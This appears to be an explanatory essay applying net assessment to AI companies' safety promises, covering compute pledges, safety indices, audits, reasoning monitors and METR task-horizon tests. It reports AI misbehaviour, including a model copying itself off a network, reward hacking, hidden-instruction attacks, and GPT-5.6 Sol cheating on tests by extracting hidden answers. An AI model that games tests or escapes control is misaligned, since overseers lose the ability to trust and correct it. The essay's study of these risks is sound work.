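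AI fits the method less well than quantum key distribution does. RAND held one workshop on AI and another on autonomous systems, but participants in other workshops also wanted to discuss AI, which can improve radars, cyber defences and much else. An assessor who examines one field at a time will miss part of AI's effect. Schmid and colleagues also acknowledge that papers and patents omit what governments and companies keep secret.

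### Looking inside AI companies

Some writers on catastrophic risk have proposed asking the same kinds of questions about AI companies that Andrew Marshall asked about Soviet ministries. They would ask what each company rewards its teams for, who makes the decisions, which groups form coalitions, how much influence each group has, and what the company thinks gives it an advantage over its rivals. They would also extend the approach to biotechnology. Marshall himself wrote the foreword to a book on biosecurity in 2010 and commissioned several studies of biological threats.

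The answers could explain why a company departs from its published plans. Suppose a company pays its engineers a bonus for releasing a model on time but pays its testers nothing extra for finding a fault. Someone who had read only the company's safety rules would expect careful testing, but the bonuses could create pressure to finish early.

These writers also want standardised records that go back many years. Researchers track AI capabilities closely but pay less attention to some other trends, such as progress in interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model), differences between national policies, and accidents in biological laboratories. Without such records, an assessor could describe a company's safety work today but could not say whether it was keeping up with AI capabilities.

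Marshall could study Soviet design bureaus for decades because they changed slowly. An AI company may replace its leaders or reorganise its safety teams within a year, so a description of its habits could soon be out of date. Supporters of the approach accept that studying habits is less useful against an adaptable rival. They are less convincing when they cite Soviet air defences as proof of what the method can achieve, since the CIA's figures suggest that American bombers had only a limited effect on Soviet spending.

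### A leaked naval dataset

In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, came across 608 labelled images of warships on a public website for sharing AI training data. The dataset's name, *Zhousidun*, is a Chinese term for Aegis, the American navy's air and missile defence system. Most of the images showed American destroyers, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. Academic researchers usually label whole ships, so the boxes suggested an interest in targeting particular parts.

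In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) used the images to estimate what a Chinese military system trained on them could do. They trained a popular, freely available detection model on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. It scored 0.926 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right objects and penalises false alarms. They then tested it on computer-generated images of a destroyer at sea, seen from many angles as a small drone or a satellite might see it, and the score fell to 0.45.

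The model found only 26 per cent of the radars and launchers in the artificial scenes, although 87 per cent of its detections were correct. At those rates, it would find 260 out of 1,000 and raise about 39 false alarms. From nearly overhead, it would find only 180. Gupta and colleagues doubted that any military would use such a model, but they expected that adding a small set of real images could make it much better. The artificial scenes may also have understated how well it would do on real photographs.

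The dataset's origin is uncertain. The account that posted it appeared to belong to ShanghaiTech University, but its creator could have been a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress an employer. Gupta and colleagues also assumed that no government is likely to have better models than those publicly available. If China's navy does have better models or images, the experiment provides little evidence of its capability.

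They called for an "adaptive net assessment" in which analysts would recreate rivals' AI systems from public code and leaked or simulated data. Their experiment covers only part of a net assessment, because it estimates what one side could detect. A full comparison would also cover how American ships would hide or defend themselves and how well American systems could find Chinese ships.

### Comparing countries and checking plans

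More recent proposals also compare countries. In May 2026, GAO, Congress's auditor, published *Artificial Intelligence*, which offers a framework for judging American competitiveness in AI. Analysts choose an outcome, such as influence over global technical standards, then select indicators, analyse the data and develop policy options. The last step departs from Marshall's rule that analysts should diagnose but not recommend. *Beyond the Benchmarks*, from the bank JPMorganChase, compares American and Chinese AI as whole systems.

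The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that openly available Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. It argues that this lead means little to armed forces, which take years to put AI to use. It also quotes a security specialist who warns that China has unpublished models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

None of these proposals compares a safety plan with the means to carry it out, but three other studies make part of that comparison. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares the risks covered by the European Union's AI rules with the questions in existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Of 13 capabilities, three had no questions, including the ability to do AI research. Offensive cyber skills had 31 questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had 17. The study identifies a shortage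 of public tests, but counting questions does not establish how many would be enough, and developers may have unpublished tests.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines which practices OpenAI's safety rules require and which they only request. For example, the rules request but do not require research into capabilities for developing nuclear and radiological weapons. An assessor needs this kind of close reading to establish what a company has promised before asking whether it has the staff and computing power to do it.

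The closest match is the GAO's audit of the Pentagon's plan for the responsible use of AI, published on 14 October 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 actions were incomplete in April. The division responsible had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the council that was supposed to help coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

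The auditors also surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The sample is too small to represent all the projects, but the staffing figures cover the whole division.

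This audit compares a safety plan with the means to carry it out, but it measures staffing against a fixed requirement. The Pentagon authorised the ten posts in 2023, and the reported findings don't show that ten people would be enough. With 300 projects, three people have 100 each, and ten would have 30. If the Pentagon filled every post but the number of projects doubled, each person would have 60. A net assessor would notice that the work had grown faster than the authorised staff, even though an auditor would find no vacancies.

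The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage, although officials had told GAO's auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Improving the written strategy had not prevented the shortage. In 2022 GAO had criticised the Pentagon's AI strategies for not fully describing the resources they needed, and it closed a recommendation on the subject after the department issued a new strategy in November 2023.

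### Who is Red?

A company that promises to keep its AI systems safe faces several obstacles rather than a single opponent. Rival developers may push it to release models before it has finished testing them. AI progress may make each new model harder to test and control. The systems may also act against their instructions. Rivals can respond to what the company does, as the Soviet Union could respond to the United States, but progress across the field will mostly continue whatever one company's safety team does.

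An assessor can deal with this by starting from a particular promise and asking how it could fail. Suppose a company promises that its most capable model will never leave its computers. Thieves could steal the model, or the model could copy itself to another network. A guard at the door might stop the thieves but would not stop the model. The assessor would have to compare the company's defences with each threat separately, much as the Office studied nuclear and conventional forces separately.

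The company might choose the opponent that makes it look strongest. If it compares its safety team only with a careless rival's, it can report a large advantage even if neither team could control its company's models. An assessor should name every opponent that could keep the company from fulfilling its promise, and explain why the assessment leaves any out.

An AI system is in one respect an easier opponent to study than the Soviet army was, because a developer can run the same model as often as it likes under different conditions, while nobody could make a Soviet division attack a thousand times. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by researchers from several countries, describes the science of measuring what AI systems can do, and what they tend to do, as immature. People often discover unexpected behaviour only after a system is in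 use. Testers who see a model do something dangerous know that it can, but if they don't see it, they may have failed to bring the behaviour out.

### Months instead of decades

The Office looked decades ahead, and three of RAND's six scores for fielding time cover waits of five years or more. In AI, a few months can separate the leading models from their competitors. RAND's preparation began months before each workshop, and the intelligence review came several weeks after it. If the means required for a safety plan double every six months, an assessment that takes nine months will understate them by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, when it appears.

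How far ahead an assessor should look depends mainly on how long the organisation needs to respond. If a company takes 18 months to recruit and train safety specialists, it has to decide now how many it will need in 18 months, however quickly its models change. Governments take years to pass laws and build expert staff. Schmid and colleagues recommend checking an assessment's inputs regularly and reassessing when necessary. For AI, an assessor could keep the 18-month outlook and update it every month or two.

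Forecasts would remain uncertain even with frequent updates. Over 18 months, a requirement that doubles every six months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every nine months grows fourfold, so a modest disagreement about the rate of progress changes the projected requirement by a factor of two. There is less evidence about AI companies than there was about Soviet military programmes, and the field's much shorter history makes the trend harder to judge. If staff numbers are flat, though, the gap grows under both forecasts.

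### Private books

The CIA estimated the cost of Soviet forces item by item despite Soviet secrecy, although its 1976 revision showed how far wrong such estimates could be. Outsiders could estimate an AI company's safety effort from job advertisements, published papers and staff profiles, but they would learn little from these about how much computing power the safety team can use, or whether it can delay a release. Gupta and colleagues were able to recreate a plausible Chinese model because the code was public and somebody had posted the data. Most organisations guard their data closely, and even companies that release their models rarely publish the training data.

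The missing facts are also about Blue, which here is the company that made the promise. The company could assess itself using records it already has. A small office inside the company could report to the board, as Marshall's reported to the Secretary of Defense. But the board could ignore the office, and executives could close it if its findings became embarrassing.

An outside auditor with legal powers would be harder to get rid of. The GAO could count the Pentagon's vacancies because it works for Congress, whereas outsiders' access to AI companies depends largely on what the companies allow. Companies have good reason to protect their training methods and security details, but much less reason to hide how many people test a model and how much time they get, since a rival would learn little from either figure.

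Once such figures affect a company's reputation, the company may be tempted to improve them on paper. It could call ordinary software engineers safety engineers and report a larger safety team without doing any more safety work. An auditor would have to ask what these engineers had done, as the Pentagon's inspector general did with Stefan Halper's contracts.

### When safety requires cooperation

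Schmid and colleagues define competition as a contest for something scarce, such as power or influence. Safety is different because one company can become safer without making its rival less safe. Suppose two companies each need 15 people to test their models, but each has only 10. Comparing the companies with each other would show no gap, although each is 5 people short.

The two companies might reduce their combined shortage of 10 people by sharing work. If 8 of the 15 people each company needs would be doing the same work, such as designing tests that suit both models, the companies would need 8 people for the shared work and 7 more each, or 22 in total. They have 20, so the shortage would fall to 2. However, both companies would miss any problems the shared tests miss, so some duplication may be worth keeping.

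A competitive assessment could discourage this. An executive who learned that a rival was 5 testers short might see a chance to get ahead while the rival caught up. An advocate of cost imposition might even welcome the rival's safety work as a burden on the rival. Some writers who want to apply net assessment to AI suggest looking instead for ways to get competitors to spend more on safety. They also argue that an assessor should ask whether the two sides could limit the competition or avoid it altogether.

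Marshall's work offers some support for this view, since he thought the West had missed a chance to trade inspections with the Soviet Union in 1958. An assessor who knows what each side fears is well placed to notice such a bargain, but it still has to be safe for both sides. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls some research on assessing dangerous capabilities an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. If the two companies could safely share the work of only 4 people instead of 8, they would need 26 in total and would still be 6 short.

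Governments face a similar problem when they promise restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers commitments the United States could make about how it would use powerful AI, such as respecting other countries' sovereignty. The United States could write this commitment into the specification for how an AI system should behave, but existing training methods sometimes fail to make systems behave as intended. A foreign government would therefore have reason to doubt the promise even if it trusted the officials who made it. Both governments would benefit from knowing how often the systems broke their specifications, provided each could trust the other's tests.

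## 2023 to 2026: the resources behind AI safety promises

Since 2023, AI developers have made many promises about safety but have seldom said how many people or how much computing power keeping them would take. OpenAI gave a figure in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI systems. Within a year, people familiar with the research team's work told a reporter that the team had received far less.

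### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to find a way of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

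The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, though one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

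Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back shares from anyone who criticised it. Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about this clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Leike supported the sources' account under his own name, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and nobody has published how much compute the team received, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

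The pledge was also hard to measure. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year:

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Total over four years | Share of OpenAI's capacity in the fourth year |
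|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 2 units for three years, then 14 | 2 | 20 | 1.8% |

The readings of the pledge differ by a factor of ten in the first year, the only one in which the team existed. The pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so even the most generous reading falls to 2.5 per cent by the fourth year, a share that few people who heard "20 per cent" can have expected.

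Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so a manager could have counted other teams' work towards the total. Under the third reading in the table, most of the computing power was due in the final year. OpenAI had therefore not broken its pledge by May 2024, although it had already disbanded the team it called its main bet on the problem.

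The full 20 per cent might not have been enough either, because nobody knew how much computing power the problem required.

More safety researchers left OpenAI that summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including co-founder John Schulman. A list of departures is weak evidence of a shortage, because the company may have hired replacements and the list doesn't show how many researchers stayed.

### Scoring the companies

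Reporters learned about the Superalignment team because its leaders quit in public, but researchers checking other promises have mostly had to rely on what companies publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against eight commitments the Biden administration obtained from them in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on 363, and the whole group settled the rest.

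On average, the companies met 53 per cent of the requirements. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, and Apple, which had joined about a year after the others, came last with 4. A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no published evidence, so a low score could mean that its safety work was poor or that it had not publicised the work well. Some high scores meant little. Every company got a point for joining a forum to share information, because all 16 belonged to the same government-run consortium. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they had no models that produced either.

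One question came close to measuring resources. It covered whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of its products. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources, the authority to act on risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, got the point, both by showing that their teams had authority. The teams assessed products before launch and could use a full range of tools against malicious users. Neither company had to say how many people were on the team. Inflection met only 37 per cent of the requirements overall, while OpenAI met 83 per cent but missed this one.

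The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of a model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results, because eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three requirements, so the average could not have exceeded 20.8 per cent.

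The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and depends more on expert judgment. Seven reviewers graded each company in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June 2026. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity.

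A small difference of opinion could have changed some of these grades. OpenAI averaged 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If one reviewer had marked OpenAI a third of a letter higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04, and it would have kept the C+ it had in the previous edition. The institute does not publish individual reviewers' grades, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

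The institute's list of indicators includes technical safety research and support for outside researchers, but not the size of a company's safety staff or the share of computing power they receive. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, both of which it could do without employing any safety researchers.

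Part of the survey covers safety teams, but the companies supply the answers themselves. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Mistral said the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. This is a fair objection to indicators that assume a company controls how people use its models, but Mistral could still report how many people test its models.

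The institute's recommendations are more informative about companies' safety resources than its grades are. It found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. It could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives, and it recommended ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The authority to stop a release matters as much as the number of safety staff, because a small team with that authority may achieve more than a much larger one that executives can overrule.

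Four companies appear in both studies. The last column is on a scale that runs up to 4.3, and for Google it refers to Google DeepMind:

| Company | White House requirements met by end of 2024 | Published evidence of an empowered trust and safety team | Safety index, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | No | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | No | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | No | 1.32 |

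The two studies ranked the four in nearly the same order, but both relied heavily on what the companies chose to publish, so they could easily share the same errors.

### The promises of 2026

A promise to pause development gives safety work more time, though not more staff or chips. Anthropic's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which AI capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when they appear. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

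Suppose a company finishes a new model every 8 months, and each model needs 12 months of work on safeguards. Under the old kind of pledge, its engineers would have to wait 4 months each time for the safety staff to catch up. Without that pledge, the same number of safety staff would fall 4 months further behind with every model and be a full year behind after three.

The argument for the change is serious. A company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, and a pledge that it would abandon under pressure is falsely reassuring. But the change also removed a reason to hire more safety staff, because under the old pledge a shortage of safeguards would have delayed the company's next product.

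According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and some made a pause depend on what competitors did. One reviewer thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Despite its weaker pledge, Anthropic's framework got the highest grade of the nine, a B-, partly because it was comparatively detailed and provided for outside audits.

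In the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. They did not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. An assessor should not count such a pause among a company's means, since no company can arrange it alone.

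Anthropic said in August 2026 that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy. This is better evidence of effort than a new policy would be, because the company gave up product work to do it. The relative increase depends on how many people were already doing this work. Adding 150 people would more than double a staff of 100 but expand a staff of 1,000 by 15 per cent. Some of the 150 may also be doing work that has little to do with AI safety as most people understand it, since reliability can mean keeping the service running.

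The move shows that a company can respond to a shortage faster by reassigning engineers, which an executive can do in a week, than by hiring. The reassigned engineers may not be much use at first, because someone who designs menus for an app does not necessarily know how to keep spies out of a data centre.

OpenAI's goal of monitoring the reasoning of all its tool-using workloads sets how much work is monitored, rather than how many staff are assigned. Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they act, and some can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read those steps and flag signs that the model intends to do something it shouldn't.

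The word "all" makes this promise unusually precise, but it also makes the requirement grow with OpenAI's business. If the models carried out 10 million such tasks a day, the monitor flagged one in a thousand, and a person could check 100 flagged cases a day, OpenAI would need 100 reviewers. If the number of tasks doubled, it would need 200, or only 20 if a better monitor flagged one in ten thousand. If the monitor did not cover 1 per cent of the original workload, 100,000 tasks a day would go unmonitored. To check the coverage, an outsider would need a complete list of the workloads and a list of the monitored ones.

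Full monitoring coverage would not necessarily stop a harmful action. Reviewers for the safety index questioned the industry's reliance on monitoring models' written reasoning because, as one put it, "detection is not prevention". After a monitor flags an action, someone still has to read the alert in time and have the power to stop the task.

### What a budget leaves out

The evidence for Anthropic's 150 engineers and OpenAI's monitoring goal comes from the companies' own statements. Developers can reasonably reply that even an audited budget would be a poor measure of safety. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's work into its broader research after dissolving the team. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described an approach based on rigorous testing of models under development and "harmony of safety and capabilities". If researchers do safety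 and capabilities work together, a separate safety budget will miss most of the safety work. The technology journalist Aaron Holmes took this possibility seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

Two hypothetical companies have 1,000 engineers each. The first has a safety team of 50. The second has no safety team, but every engineer spends a tenth of the week on safety, which adds up to 100 full-time jobs. A count of safety staff would give 50 for the first company and none for the second, although the second does twice as much safety work.

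Computing power is no easier to divide between safety and product development. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could count the computing used under either category. Spending also shows what a company gives up for safety better than what it achieves, just as the CIA's ruble estimates showed what Soviet forces cost better than what they could do.

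These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but companies still need records. The second company's safety work is easier to lose than the first's. If a deadline cuts each engineer's safety time from a tenth of the week to a twentieth, the company loses the equivalent of 50 people working on safety, and no one resigns or has anything to tell a reporter. A company that spreads safety across its staff could record the hours they spend on it, as law firms do for each client.

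Another answer is to measure how the models behave. Late in 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker with 17 tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's two leading models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

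A company that achieves a low rate with few staff deserves credit, but the ranking depends on the test. Google's newer models did best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, and attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3 per cent of the time. The results also cover only existing models, so they don't measure whether a company has enough people to make its next model, which may be harder to control, behave as well. Gray Swan says it pays for its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though it also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose model came last at resisting hidden instructions.

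Developers' second objection is that disclosure can help thieves and spies. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing everything about how developers protect model weights could weaken that protection. Theft and spying are real dangers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. In October 2026, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #190* that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug.

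This is a reason for a company to carefully vet anyone it lets inside, but a weaker reason to publish nothing. For each of the three weight-security requirements, at least one company met it publicly, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk. A company could also give an auditor its full figures and tell the public only whether its safety effort was growing faster or slower than the use of its models.

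### Who may look inside

The American government has looked at some models before their release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview for selected partners. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the government had asked for the limited preview so that it could assess the model's capabilities. Such an assessment can establish what malicious users might do with a model, but officials can complete it without learning how many people at OpenAI work on preventing such misuse.

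In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with enough access could answer most of the questions that the Superalignment team's members could discuss only anonymously. They could compare computing budgets with promises, count a monitor's unread alerts, and find out whether a safety team had ever stopped a release.

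The value of embedded evaluators depends on the terms of the arrangement, which the word "embedded" doesn't specify. If the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can dismiss them, they have much the same reason for caution as the contractors who depended on the Office of Net Assessment. They also need permission to publish unwelcome findings. By late autumn OpenAI had begun to admit evaluators, but Zvi called them only "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*, and two issues later he still wrote of "at least some form" of the arrangement. He often criticizes AI companies, so his descriptions are weaker evidence than the contract would be.

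Two other events that autumn are relevant to how safe it is to rely on a company's permission. According to Zvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October without a good public explanation. The company may have had proper reasons, and how large a loss this was depends on the size of their team. He also noted that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had regained access, so it must have been without access for a time.

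Amodei then published a second essay, which Zvi, in *AI #197*, summarises as a five-part plan for legislation and steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. In the same weeks, OpenAI published figures over time for its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as one way to track progress. These figures help an assessor estimate the progress that safety staff have to keep up with. If there were also figures over time for the number of safety staff or the computing power they use, an outsider could see whether safety resources were growing as the models improved.

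On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor who reports to a board committee is less exposed to pressure from the executives who set safety budgets. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can leave. If a company's safety framework does not specify a number of staff or a share of computing power, the auditor will also have nothing to check the company's resources against.

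Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a state law that requires audits of AI developers starting in 2028. A legal duty is much harder to drop than a promise, but the first audits will come at least 15 months after the White House accord, and that delay matters in a field that changes this fast.

Congress could act sooner. By Wiblin's count, the November 2026 elections gave the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying bills. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that narrower measures, including mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections, might get that much support from both parties.

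Whistleblower protection matters alongside audits because employees often know about a shortage first. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team knew months before anyone outside the company that managers were refusing their requests for computing power. With legal protection and a regulator to go to, they could have reported the shortage before OpenAI disbanded the team, when the company could still have fixed it.

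## A worked case: testing capacity against AI progress

A developer that promises to test its newest models needs tests hard enough for them. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, defines a Critical level for AI self-improvement, roughly the point at which AI systems could do AI research and development without people. Stated as an outcome, OpenAI's commitment is to find out whether a new model has reached that level.

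Andrew Marshall's four questions can be applied to this commitment if the pace of AI progress takes the place of Red, the adversary. The answers are only an illustration, because they treat one outside organisation's tests as the sole means of measurement and use some invented figures.

### What METR's tests can measure

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, evaluates AI models, sometimes before their release. Its best-known measure is the task horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system runs. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

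*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays experienced specialists to do self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form of the curve, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

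1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*),

where *H* is the model's horizon and *k* sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours completes 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks.

METR needs tasks on both sides of a model's horizon to locate it. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more, and only five took 16. On METR's curve, a model with a horizon of 50 hours would complete 76 per cent of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of 200 hours would complete 93 per cent. With only five such tasks, that is an average of 3.8 successes against 4.6, so METR could easily miss a fourfold difference in horizon.

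By February METR (2026) considered the new suite nearly saturated. After correcting a mistake in its analysis in March, it put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Three other recent models had no measurement. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says its capacity is limited.

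OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different difficulty in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
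| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the lowest horizon figure would put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The highest figure is about 24 times larger. If horizons double every four months, that difference amounts to a year and a half of progress.

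METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level, but relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The horizon had been much more useful in late 2025, when METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models. That model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, well inside the range of the tests.

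The conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol may well have been right, but by the summer of 2026 METR could no longer establish it with its own tests.

### The new tests of November

METR has since replaced the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives results from new tests. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

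The old trend predicted this fairly well. Doubling every four months from 16 hours gives 45 hours after six months, close to a 40-hour working week. The agreement is only rough, since the tasks differ and 16 hours was a minimum for Mythos, but it gives some reason to trust the trend for planning.

### How fast the requirement grows

Testers need more working time as the horizon lengthens. Suppose a reliable measurement requires 20 tasks, each about as long as the horizon, and three people must complete each task. With a 16-hour horizon, that is 960 hours of work. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 128 hours after a year, and timing the tasks takes 7,680 hours.

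The November figures make the requirement larger. The horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, so it reaches about 400 hours after a year, and the timing work grows from 2,400 hours to about 24,000. If testers could buy 10,000 hours of such work a year, they would have 7,600 to spare today and be 14,000 short in a year. They would need even more hours if many people failed, because METR averages only successful attempts.

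OpenAI's safety effort has grown, but more slowly than the work of timing tasks, which would grow tenfold in a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September 2026. At that pace, they would multiply by about 2.4 in a year. The comparison is loose because most safety research is not testing.

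A large developer could easily afford to fix a shortage of hours, since 14,000 hours at $150 an hour cost $2.1 million. Calendar time is harder to reduce, because hiring more people lets testers time more tasks at once but does not make any one task shorter. A person working 40 hours a week needs ten weeks for a 400-hour task. Eventually a task at the current horizon takes a person longer than the horizon takes to double, so the result is out of date when it arrives.

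If the horizon starts at *H* hours and doubles every *d* months, or *w* weeks, this happens after *d* × log₂(40*w*/*H*) months. METR's January estimates provide the shortest and longest doubling times below, the first fitted to models since 2024 and the second to models since 2019:

| Doubling time | From 16 hours in May 2026 | From 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 months (summer 2027) | 11 months (autumn 2027) |
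| 3.6 months | 19 months (December 2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| 4 months | 22 months (March 2028) | 16 months (spring 2028) |
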